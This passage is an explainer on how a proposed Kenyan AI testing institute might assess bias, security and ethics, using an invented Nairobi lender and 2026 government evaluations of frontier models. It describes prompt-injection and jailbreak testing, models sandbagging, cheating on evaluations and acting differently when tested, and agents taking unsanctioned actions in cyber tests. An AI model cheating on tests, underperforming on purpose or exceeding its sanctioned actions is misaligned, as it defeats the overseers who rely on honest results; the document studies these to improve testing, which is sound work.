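selection rate × repayment among the approved = share who would repay × (1 − false rejection rate)

For the urban group, both sides of the equation come to 0.72 (0.78 × 0.923 and 0.80 × 0.90). For the rural group, both come to 0.56. If the selection rate, the repayment rate among the approved and the false rejection rate were the same in both groups, the share of applicants who would repay would also have to be the same. That share is 80% in the urban group and 70% in the rural group, so at least one of the three measures must differ. The only exception is a system that approves none of the applicants who would repay.

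Suppose the lender also approved 78% of rural applicants. It would have to approve 160 more people, but only 140 of those it now refuses would repay. Even if it approved all 140, the repayment rate among approved rural borrowers would fall to 89.7%. The false rejection rate would then be zero for rural applicants and still 10% for urban ones.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions:

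- scores are calibrated within each group
- people who would repay get the same average score in both groups
- people who would default get the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome being predicted. They can hold approximately only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with loan officers wouldn't avoid the problem.

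A lender shouldn't be allowed to use this result to excuse every gap. A better model might have approved 630 good rural borrowers and 52 defaulters. The rural group would then have the same false rejection rate as the urban group (10%) and almost the same repayment rate (92.4%). Selection rates would still differ, with 68% of rural applicants approved. But the doubled false rejection rate is partly due to how poorly the model tells good rural borrowers from bad ones, so the higher rural default rate doesn't make it inevitable.

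### How many people to test

A gap in a test may be partly luck. The usual 95% interval for the gap in false rejection rates is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 800 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 700)

which runs from about 6 to 14 percentage points. The assessor can be fairly confident that the gap is real.

With 100 people in each group and the same percentages, only 80 urban and 70 rural borrowers would count towards the false rejection rates, and the interval would run from about −1 to 21 points. Reporting "no significant difference" would be technically correct but badly misleading, because the data would also be consistent with a gap of 20 points.

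The other measures are uncertain too. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the interval for the ratio of selection rates is about 0.75 to 0.84, so the test can't establish whether the lender's ratio is above or below four-fifths. The 2-point difference in repayment could easily be due to chance.

Small groups are the hardest to test. A sample of 1,000 rural applicants might include only 40 older women, so an assessor will have to deliberately collect more of their applications to draw conclusions about them. Testing many groups increases the risk of false alarms. An assessor who makes 20 comparisons at the 95% confidence level should expect about one false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike.

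### The applicants a lender refuses

A real lender wouldn't have the numbers in the table. It would know that 560 approved rural borrowers repaid and 60 defaulted, but not whether the 380 it refused would have repaid. Its rural false rejection rate could be anywhere from 0%, if none of them would have repaid, to about 40%, if all of them would have. For the urban group, the range is 0% to 23%.

Rejected applicants, whose repayment behavior the lender can't observe, often outnumber accepted ones. According to *Hidden Tails* (2026), the 2012 data from the American lending platform LendingClub include 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and had 169 defaults. Lenders have statistical methods for guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved, but the paper concludes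 that data like these can't determine the answer.

Some shortcuts for handling missing data on rejected applicants are worse than admitting that the data is missing. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that if an assessor looks only at accepted applicants, the gap in false rejections is always zero, because none of them were rejected. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a Malaysian study, used another shortcut. It ran a model built on approved applicants on 264 rejected ones. The model rated 97% of them high risk, which the study took as a sign that the rejections weren't arbitrary. But the model had no data on what happens when such people get loans, so its agreement with the lender proves little.

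The best remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. This is cheaper in Kenya than in most places because first loans can be very small. The government's Hustler Fund, for example, starts at 500 shillings, or about $4. Lending that much to 200 refused applicants from each group would cost at most 200,000 shillings, roughly $1,600. In the invented case, it would narrow the estimated range for the rural false rejection rate from 0–40% to about 17–23%.

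The experiment is limited because someone who repays 500 shillings might not repay 20,000, and it would be unfair to tell a credit bureau about participants who default. If a lender won't run it, the assessor could check whether refused applicants later repaid loans from other lenders. But the bureaus' records are incomplete, and people who found another lender may be more likely to repay than those who didn't. At a minimum, the assessor should publish the range of possible false rejection rates instead of a single guess.

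### Looking for causes and retesting

Other inputs can stand in for "rural", so removing it may not remove the gap. The startup that Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot checks whether several people have used the same phone to borrow, which can be a sign of fraud. But sharing a phone is also common in rural areas and among poorer people in towns.

An assessor can test this by taking real rural applications, changing only the shared-phone field, and counting how many decisions change. They should then check whether approved borrowers who share phones repay less often than others with the same score. If they repay just as often, the model is wrongly penalising an ordinary habit. If they repay less often, the lender has a harder choice, because the field helps predict repayment but still counts against people for being poor.

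Other causes lie outside the model. Young people and rural women often have no credit bureau records, so the model has less data about them. The loan may also be badly designed. A farmer who gets paid at harvest might default on a 14-day loan but repay a four-month one. The lender would then have partly caused the high rural default rate that its model learns.

After a fix, the assessor should repeat every measure on new applicants, since a change tuned to the old ones will probably look better on them than it really is. Suppose the lender drops the shared-phone field and the model now approves 630 good rural borrowers and 90 defaulters. The rural false rejection rate falls to 10%, matching the urban rate, and the ratio of selection rates rises to 0.92. But repayment among approved rural borrowers drops to 87.5%, and 30 more rural people default. This looks like an improvement overall, though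 the lender may disagree. The assessor should report both effects and check that the fix hasn't harmed another group, such as urban women.

### Studies in East Africa and in Kiswahili

Kanziga and colleagues tested a different kind of fairness, whether some people get decisions that are harder to explain. They used surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda from 2016 to 2018. Their system combined a simple scorecard with a machine-learning correction that is harder to interpret, and they measured how much the correction contributed to each prediction. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to be in the group whose predictions relied most on the correction. People with no more than primary schooling were 32 points more likely to be in that group than people with more schooling. Men and women hardly differed.

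The system predicted who had a bank account, not who would default, so the figures don't apply to loan decisions. Part of the gap may come from the formula, which tends to put people with a low predicted chance of having an account in the hard-to-explain category. Lenders still have reason to check for such a gap, because a refused applicant in that category will find it harder to get a clear reason.

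#### Language models

A lender that uses a general-purpose model has to test it across languages as well as demographic groups. Some Kenyan startups, for instance, reconstruct applicants' finances from their text messages, and a model that is less accurate in one language could misjudge applicants whose messages are in that language.

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, each in English and Kiswahili. Another AI model judged whether the completions were stereotyped. The overall share judged stereotyped barely differed between languages, at 43.4% in English and 44.8% in Kiswahili for GPT-5.2, and about 38% in both for Gemini. An assessor who looked only at these totals would have missed that GPT-5.2's rate on race and ethnicity was 39.2% in English but 51.2% in Kiswahili.

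GPT-5.2 also refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Kiswahili ones. The prompts were harmless, so Kiswahili speakers arguably got better service here. But if refusals depend on English wording, the model may also fail to refuse harmful prompts in Kiswahili.

The study used machine-translated prompts, in which native speakers found systematic errors. On a separate set of posts, its AI judge was also 8 points less accurate at spotting sources of stress in Kiswahili. The researchers think these problems made the differences look smaller than they are, but bad translations could also have created some of the differences.

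Oketch and colleagues avoided the translation problem by collecting 2,170 answers that Kenyans wrote themselves, including some in Sheng, an urban slang that mixes Kiswahili and English. The respondents described their health knowledge and their feelings about doctors, and models predicted their survey scores from the text. On trust in doctors, the best language model scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple statistical method based on word frequencies scored 0.71. An English model had scored 0.845 in a similar earlier study.

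The researchers also found ethnic differences. SwahBERT, a model built for Kiswahili, tended to rank Kamba respondents as more trusting of doctors, relative to other Kenyans, than their survey answers warranted. Evidently, training a model on a local language doesn't guarantee that it treats all speakers of that language alike.

Government testers from several countries, including Kenya, tested two open models in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Kiswahili answers sometimes switched into English, repeated the question or addressed a different one. In Kiswahili, the share of acceptable answers differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two models. The exercise tested safeguards, not bias, but it suggests that one model's good result in Kiswahili does not reliably predict another's.

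The models in these three language studies are all at least about a year old, and current ones may do better.

### What a test done abroad leaves out

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test's technical rigour from its fit to the place where people will use the system. A rigorous bias test from abroad can fit local use very poorly. An American test, for example, might carefully compare Black and white applicants but never compare Kamba with Kikuyu ones. It would probably also omit shared phones, mobile-money messages and Sheng.

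The underlying rates would differ as well. A model could make equally few false rejections in two American groups but far more in one Kenyan group than another, because the Kenyan groups differ in ways the American test didn't measure. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the mistake of applying one setting's results to another as the "portability trap". AISI's reports wouldn't supply the missing measurements, since bias is outside its remit.

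*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives examples of harms that tests of frontier models can miss. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, mentions credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers and a UN scientific panel's finding that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

Foreign tests are still useful for deciding what to check first. If a model stereotypes an ethnic group in English, or treats people without formal jobs badly in Brazil, a Kenyan assessor should look for the same fault. To test for language bias in loan decisions, the assessor could ask native speakers to write 500 applications in both English and natural Kiswahili, with the same financial facts in each pair. They could then count how often the lender's system approves one version and refuses the other. They should also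 submit some applications twice in the same language, to see how often the decision changes even when the language doesn't.

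## Testing for security and dangerous capabilities

A security test of an AI system can check whether somebody could attack the system, for example to read a lender's customer records, or whether the system could help an attacker or do harm by itself. The check proposed for KAISI is most likely about attacks on the system, while AISI and CAISI put much of their effort into finding out what models could help attackers do.

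A frontier model may resist nearly every attempt to trick it and still be able to break into a company's network when its user asks. Anyone who certifies a system as "secure" should therefore state whether they tested its resistance to manipulation, its dangerous capabilities, or both.

### Testing whether somebody can attack a system

The Nairobi lender sends applicants' mobile-money histories to a general-purpose model, which returns a score. The lender's assessor should test a copy of the system filled with invented customers, because tests on the live system could expose real people's records or change their loan decisions. The assessor also needs written permission from the lender, and probably from the model maker.

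Data leakage happens when a system shows information to someone who shouldn't have it. To test for it, the assessor can give the invented customers unusual, easily searchable names and account numbers, use the system as applicants and loan officers would, and ask it for things it shouldn't reveal. They look for those names and numbers in its replies, error messages and logs. They should also check what the lender sends to the model's maker, which may include names and phone numbers when the model needs only the transactions.

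Access controls determine who can see or change what. To test them, the assessor lists the roles (applicant, loan officer, manager, the supplier's engineer, someone who left last month) and the actions that matter, such as reading a record or changing the score cut-off. Five roles and eight actions make 40 combinations, few enough to test them all. The list of roles should also include the model, because if it can look up every customer while it scores one, anyone who tricks it may reach every customer's data.

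Manipulated inputs can contain false facts or hidden instructions. To test for false facts, the assessor takes applications that the lender rightly refuses, makes changes that a real applicant could easily make, and counts how many refusals turn into approvals. Hidden instructions are a risk when the system reads free text, such as applicants' text messages, because somebody can write text meant to direct the model rather than inform it. The risk is greater if the model is an agent, meaning it can also take actions such as sending emails.

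#### An American test of hidden instructions

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a careful test of this kind. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which means anyone can download and run it. The testers ran it and other models as agents in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. They hid hostile instructions in that material and recorded whether each agent carried out the attacker's task. The test used four such tasks and three hiding places.

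The testers started with 31 attacks that were already public. For each model and situation, they picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success rate on a different set. Using the same set for both would have exaggerated its success rate, since some of that success would have been luck.

None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models, whose developers don't release the weights. This test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, though it covered only one task and one place to hide the attack.

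A lender that uses GLM-5.2 can't assume this result applies to its own system. The lender's instructions to the model, and the records it lets the model read, might create weaknesses that CAISI's simulated office didn't have.

#### Counting the results

An attacker can usually exploit a fault in access controls every time, so the assessor can list the faults and how serious each one is. But a model's answers vary between attempts, so the assessor needs to measure the share of attacks that succeed. The assessor should decide before testing whether a partial success counts.

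A rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about one in 20. Finding no failures in 300 trials is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.

Attackers can also try more than once. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

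1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The table shows how much testing it takes to bring that number down.

| Trials with no successful attack | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Even these figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble what attackers will do. An assessor who tries three hundred rewordings of one trick learns a lot about that trick but little about others. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt may be better than their first.

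Because no affordable test can show that a model is almost impossible to trick, the lender should limit the damage that one successful attempt can do. It could let the model see only the current applicant's record, block users who make repeated suspicious attempts, and have a person approve unusual loans. The assessor can test these measures too. If nobody at the lender noticed the assessor's 300 attempts to trick the system, the assessor should report that, even if every attempt failed.

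### How testers evaluate a frontier model

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities start from the opposite end. The testers take the attacker's place and find out how much the model helps.

#### Choosing the threat

Testers need a specific scenario because "cyberattacks" is too broad to test. A more useful description would be a criminal with modest skills who has already got into a small company's network and wants to take it over. Testers can use this to decide which tasks to set, which tools to allow and which people to compare the model with. They can also see that the test leaves out how the criminal got in.

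For biological and chemical weapons, testers can't safely let anyone complete the real task, so they have to use questions or harmless substitutes, which may resemble that task only loosely.

#### Question sets

The cheapest test is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers can put the same questions to dozens of models and have a computer mark them. But the best models now do so well on many of these sets that the scores hardly separate them, as some of CAISI's July results show:

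| Test (scores out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software faults, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting software vulnerabilities (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

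GLM-5.2 scored within two points of Mythos Preview on the science questions but less than half as high on exploiting vulnerabilities. The two models would have seemed about equally capable from the science scores alone.

The two programming tests show why some testers keep their questions secret. GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. A model's training data may include the answers to a public test, which would inflate its score. The private test also uses a different task, so secrecy may explain only part of the difference.

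Testers also need to ask whether a test's questions measure the ability they care about. NIST calls this construct validity and gives the example of whether accuracy on maths problems proves mathematical reasoning. Similarly, a model that answers questions about laboratory methods may be no help to someone doing the laboratory work.

Guidance on this testing is recent. CAISI opened its draft on automated question sets, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, to comments until March 2026 and observed that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, Kenya belongs to the international network of government testers that has published its own list of agreed practices and open questions. KAISI would therefore have guidance to start from.

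#### Long tasks with tools

Attackers have to carry out many steps, recover from mistakes and use software. Testers imitate this by giving an agent a goal and a set of tools and letting it work for hours.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each one, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit (code that takes advantage of the vulnerability) that it can. It gets credit for each of 16 levels of control it demonstrates, so testers can see models getting closer to a dangerous ability before any of them has it.

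A cyber range is a whole simulated network. AISI and CAISI have used one called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

#### Comparing the model with people

The 20-hour figure lets the testers compare a model with an expert. A model that completes the range alone can replace many hours of scarce skill. But for some threats it matters more to compare novices with and without the model, because many more people would be dangerous if they had an expert's help.

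Researchers measure this by randomly assigning novices to two groups, giving one group the model, and comparing how many in each complete the task. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methods for these "human uplift studies". CAISI's draft guidance on the subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, came out in November 2026.

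Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 16 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 32%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 29 percentage points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. To detect a difference of that size reliably, researchers would need about 200 people in each group, and the developer might release a better model before they finished recruiting.

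The result also depends on the comparison group. If that group can use last year's model, the study measures only how much more the new model helps. Each study in a series could then find a small improvement while the total help available to novices became large.

#### Testing safeguards

Capability and safeguards need separate tests, because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that is unable to. In its July assessment, CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with the developers' outer filters switched off. It then switched the filters back on to test what the public would get. The refusals trained into the models stayed active in both tests.

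CAISI's safeguard test for hacking used 30 openly malicious requests. The testers made each request directly, then again using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both ways, but it never refused when the testers gave it ten long exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when a request isn't obviously malicious, a weakness that the 30 short requests alone would not have revealed.

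The testers also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, which mattered because jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The equivalent biology test scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so a confident wrong answer could count as a failure of the safeguards.

For open-weight models, all such results are a best case, because someone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't stop them.

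#### Reporting to the developer

The developer can act only on findings it can reproduce. A useful report gives the exact model version, the filters that were on, the tools and computing budget, the number of attempts and how the testers scored them. It includes records of what the model did in the most worrying runs. It also lists what the testers didn't have time for, so that nobody mistakes a gap in the testing for a good result.

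Testers should normally leave the details of a working jailbreak out of their public report until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. They should then test whether the fix works and whether it also blocks harmless requests.

### What AISI and CAISI found in 2026

The most detailed results that the two institutes published in 2026 are for Chinese open-weight models:

| Model | Tester and month of publication | Main result |
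|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May | About eight months behind leading American models overall |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, July | Similar at hacking to closed models from four to seven months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI jointly, July | Well below the best American models at hacking, but above GLM-5.2 |
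| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed at that point. It soon lost that position.

#### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, which was good timing because Moonshot could, in principle, still have delayed the weights. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

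UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these main results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome, full control of the target software | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
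| Attempts that completed "The Last Ones" | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is perhaps the most important result, because it shows that the model can take over a small, badly defended network by itself once somebody has given it a way in. Its success rate is much less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 45%. But an attacker doesn't need the model to be reliable. If the true rate were 10%, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

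The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had made sure there was a way to attack it successfully. The way Moonshot hosted the model also meant the testers could run only some of their usual tests, so they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

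#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2, and CAISI published its assessment of the model on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing GLM-5.3 with its own products, so an outside check would be welcome. The finding about GLM-5.3 is still plausible because CAISI's long tasks got past the safeguards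 of GLM-5.2.

#### How far to trust the comparisons

CAISI's mission includes ensuring American dominance of AI standards, so readers have some reason to be wary when it reports that Chinese models are behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes its first DeepSeek evaluation, in 2025, which covered cost, censorship and how widely people use the models, as well as security.

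The figures look fairly sound. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability about equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and the AI Security Institute in London reached the same conclusion using its own short hacking tasks. Outsiders can download the model and rerun the public tests, though not the private ones.

The number of months a model trails the leading ones is still an awkward measure of its safety. A model that is six months behind may already be good enough at hacking to do serious harm. AISI counted the improvements by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April among the largest it had seen. An open-weight model that matches those models a few months later will be available without the same safeguards.

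#### Less public evidence on closed models

The two institutes tested these open-weight models after release. They have published less about their tests of closed American models, which take place before release under agreements with developers and could still change the release. The institutes did publish joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024, but the models they tested are now far out of date.

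### Why a score can mislead

If testers get a model to do something, they have shown that it can, at least under the test's conditions. They can't rule out an ability just because they failed to elicit it, since other testers, or the same ones with more time or money, might succeed.

Small choices by the testers can change the score. When CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, the model scored 5–10% lower. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI tends to get lower scores than other testers, probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text it lets models produce. GLM-5.2 has two official scores on ExploitBench, 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. That gap may be partly due to chance, but a similar gap could matter if a government restricted models above a fixed score.

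CAISI guards against a poor test setup by reproducing some of the developer's published results before relying on its own. Testers can also double the time or computing power the model is given and see whether its score rises. If it does, they haven't reached the model's limit, and a more patient attacker might get further.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports NIST's related complaint that many testers don't adequately measure the uncertainty in their scores. Without that measurement, a developer could present a high score that was due to chance as an improvement, or a chance low score on a dangerous-capability test as evidence of safety.

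#### Models that behave differently in tests

A model may also act differently because something about the task suggests that it is a test. It might refuse a dangerous request that it would accept from an ordinary user, or take risks because it treats the situation as fictional. After an incident in its cyber tests in July 2026, AISI couldn't be certain when the agents had understood that their actions were real, and the evidence from its early analysis was mixed.

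A model that deliberately did badly on tests would be even harder to deal with, because more effort by the testers might not reveal it. They could compare its results on obviously artificial tasks and realistic ones, read its written reasoning, or train it briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises more than so little training should allow. None of these checks is conclusive, and they need more access than an ordinary customer gets. A tester who can only send requests and read replies would have to rely mostly on making the test realistic.

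#### Scores that are too high

Models can also reach correct answers by cheating. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the private testing firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions in one evaluation but succeeding at multistage attacks in another. If a model finds the answer in the test files, its score is weak evidence of its hacking skill. CAISI has also written about cheating by agents.

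The remedy is for testers to read the records of what the model did, or at least a good sample of them, before publishing the score. This is tedious, but it also lets them catch the opposite problem, a model that failed because a tool was broken.

### Why testers need secure facilities

In July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs during AISI's cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting real-world harm. eWEEK reported that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in tests of their own models at around the same time.

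AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the end of September. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI made before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. The monitoring may be the most valuable change, because staff can stop a run when they see a problem instead of discovering it afterwards.

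Cutting a model off from the internet makes a test safer but less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so an isolated model may look less capable than it is. AISI therefore allows only the connections a test needs and requires a reason for each. This seems right, although it makes every test slower to prepare.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include checking that monitoring works, keeping evidence, confirming that containment holds before restarting, and notifying the government. A new testing body could use the list to decide whether it is ready to start testing.

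KAISI could test a lender's scoring software without such a facility. For most of the work, a separate copy of the system, with invented customers and no connection to the real one, would be enough. KAISI would need the facility before testing a frontier model's ability to hack, and until then it could read the results from the institutes in London, Washington and Tokyo.

However, KAISI would need good security of its own from the first day. An institute that collects loan records for bias tests and lists of faults that lenders haven't yet fixed would attract the attackers it is supposed to help keep out. Independent testers should try to break into KAISI's systems before any lender has to hand over data.

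## Checking compliance with ethical standards

Besides bias and security, KAISI would check whether systems comply with ethical standards. This is the vaguest of the three tasks, but an assessor can make much of it specific by defining what would count as a breach and then looking for one. The rest depends on political choices, or on impact assessments that companies write about themselves. Kenyan law already requires one kind of impact assessment before deployment, but in the Worldcoin case a company collected people's iris scans for months before the regulator noticed.

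### Turning a principle into a check

The Parliament of Kenya's digest of the AI Bill lists six subjects for the Commissioner's ethical guidelines. The Bill will probably fail, but the list is still a useful guide to what a Kenyan institute might have to check. Oraro calls the guidelines non-binding, but since a harmful breach would be an offence, companies would need to know exactly what the guidelines require.

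An ethical principle such as "human oversight" is too vague to check. A rule that a person must be able to overturn an AI system's loan refusals is clearer. A rule that reviewers must catch at least 70% of wrong refusals is clearer still, because a lender can fail it. But the 70% figure doesn't follow from the principle, so somebody has to choose it.

Here is how the six subjects might apply to the Nairobi lender that scores applicants with an American company's model:

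| Subject | What an assessor can test | What the lender can only document | What is a political choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Gaps in refusals between groups | Why it compared those groups | How large a gap to allow |
| Privacy and dignity | Leaks, and whether applicants understand the privacy notice | Why it needs each kind of data | Whether lenders may read text messages at all |
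| Human oversight | How many errors reviewers catch | Who answers for a wrong decision | Which decisions a person must always make |
| Sustainability | Electricity used by the lender's own computers | The model maker's energy and carbon figures | How much energy the service is worth |
| Access to benefits | Whether the service works on a cheap phone and in Kiswahili | Plans to reach people it now misses | Who should benefit first, and who pays |
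| Synthetic media | Whether AI-generated adverts carry a label | Consent from the people they depict | Whether to allow such adverts |

Bias, privacy and oversight are the easiest to test. Assessors mostly have to check sustainability from documents, because the lender can't measure the electricity its model uses in another company's data centre. Access to benefits is mostly a political question. An assessor can test whether the service works on a cheap phone, but not whether the lender owes anything to people who have no phone.

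Even respect for dignity can be partly tested, since it includes telling people what they are agreeing to. The assessor could ask 30 applicants to read the privacy notice and then explain, in their own words, what data the lender takes and who receives it. If only nine can do it, the notice doesn't work, even if a lawyer approved it.

### Testing human oversight

The Bill would require a qualified person to be able to override a system when its decisions may affect people's rights. A lender could satisfy that wording by adding a page to its staff manual. To find out whether the safeguard works, an assessor has to give the lender's reviewers some wrong answers and see whether they override them.

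Suppose a loan officer reviews every application that the system refuses. Over a few weeks, the assessor adds 200 invented cases to the officer's work. In 160 of them, the refusal is correct under the lender's own rules. In the other 40, the file shows that the refusal is wrong because the system misread an income or counted a debt that belonged to the phone number's previous owner. The officer knows that the lender runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.

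The officer overturns 12 of the 40 wrong refusals, so the safeguard works 30% of the time. If the system wrongly refuses 100 people a month for similar reasons, the officer would overturn about 30 of those refusals.

The assessor also needs to know how many of the 160 correct refusals the officer overturned. Someone who overturned three in ten refusals at random would also catch about 12 errors, but would wrongly overturn about 48 correct refusals. If the officer overturned only eight correct refusals, they are using some judgment but still missing most of the errors.

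With 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for the officer's catch rate is wide, from about 17% to 47%, but all of it is below half. The result covers only one officer, so the assessor should test several. Catch rates in real work may be even lower, because people tend to look harder for errors when they keep finding them.

Breaking the results down by type of error can show what to fix. For example, the officer might have caught 10 of the 15 misread incomes but only two of the 25 old debts, because the screen doesn't show when the applicant registered the phone number. Adding that date would probably help more than another training course. The assessor should then repeat the test with new cases.

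### A human rights impact assessment, step by step

The planted errors test one safeguard against one kind of mistake. A human rights impact assessment is meant to find the other ways a system could harm people. The Bill would require one before deployment but leaves its form to regulations. The lender could carry out the assessment in five steps.

An ethics check starts with a list of who is affected. The list should include not only loan applicants but also relatives whose names and numbers are in an applicant's phone, people who can't apply because they have no suitable phone, and borrowers who get loans they can't repay.

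Next, the lender estimates how badly each group could suffer and how likely that is. Say it has 10,000 applicants a month and judges one in 200 by a previous phone owner's debts. That harms 50 people a month, but each loses only a small loan and can apply again once the lender corrects the record. A leak of applicants' text messages might happen once in ten years, but it could expose 100,000 people and nobody could undo it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights advise companies that can't deal with everything at once to start with the most severe harms, including those that delay would make irreversible. The lender should therefore not rank the leak last just because it is unlikely.

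The third step is consultation. The record should list whom the lender asked, when, what they said and what the lender did about it. The date matters because a meeting held after the lender has signed a contract with its supplier is unlikely to change much. An assessor can also phone a few of the people consulted to ask whether the record is accurate.

Then the lender states what it will change. This should be a commitment that others can check, such as "From 1 March, the system will ignore debts from before the applicant registered the number", rather than "Staff will be more careful with old debts", which is impossible to check. The lender should also say which findings would make it delay or cancel the launch. If it can't think of any, the assessment probably won't affect whether it launches.

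Finally, the person who signs the document should be a manager who has the authority to delay the launch and will have to answer for the decision later, not the consultant who wrote it.

### The Canadian and European versions

Canada turns these questions into a score through a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they automate administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into. Higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement.

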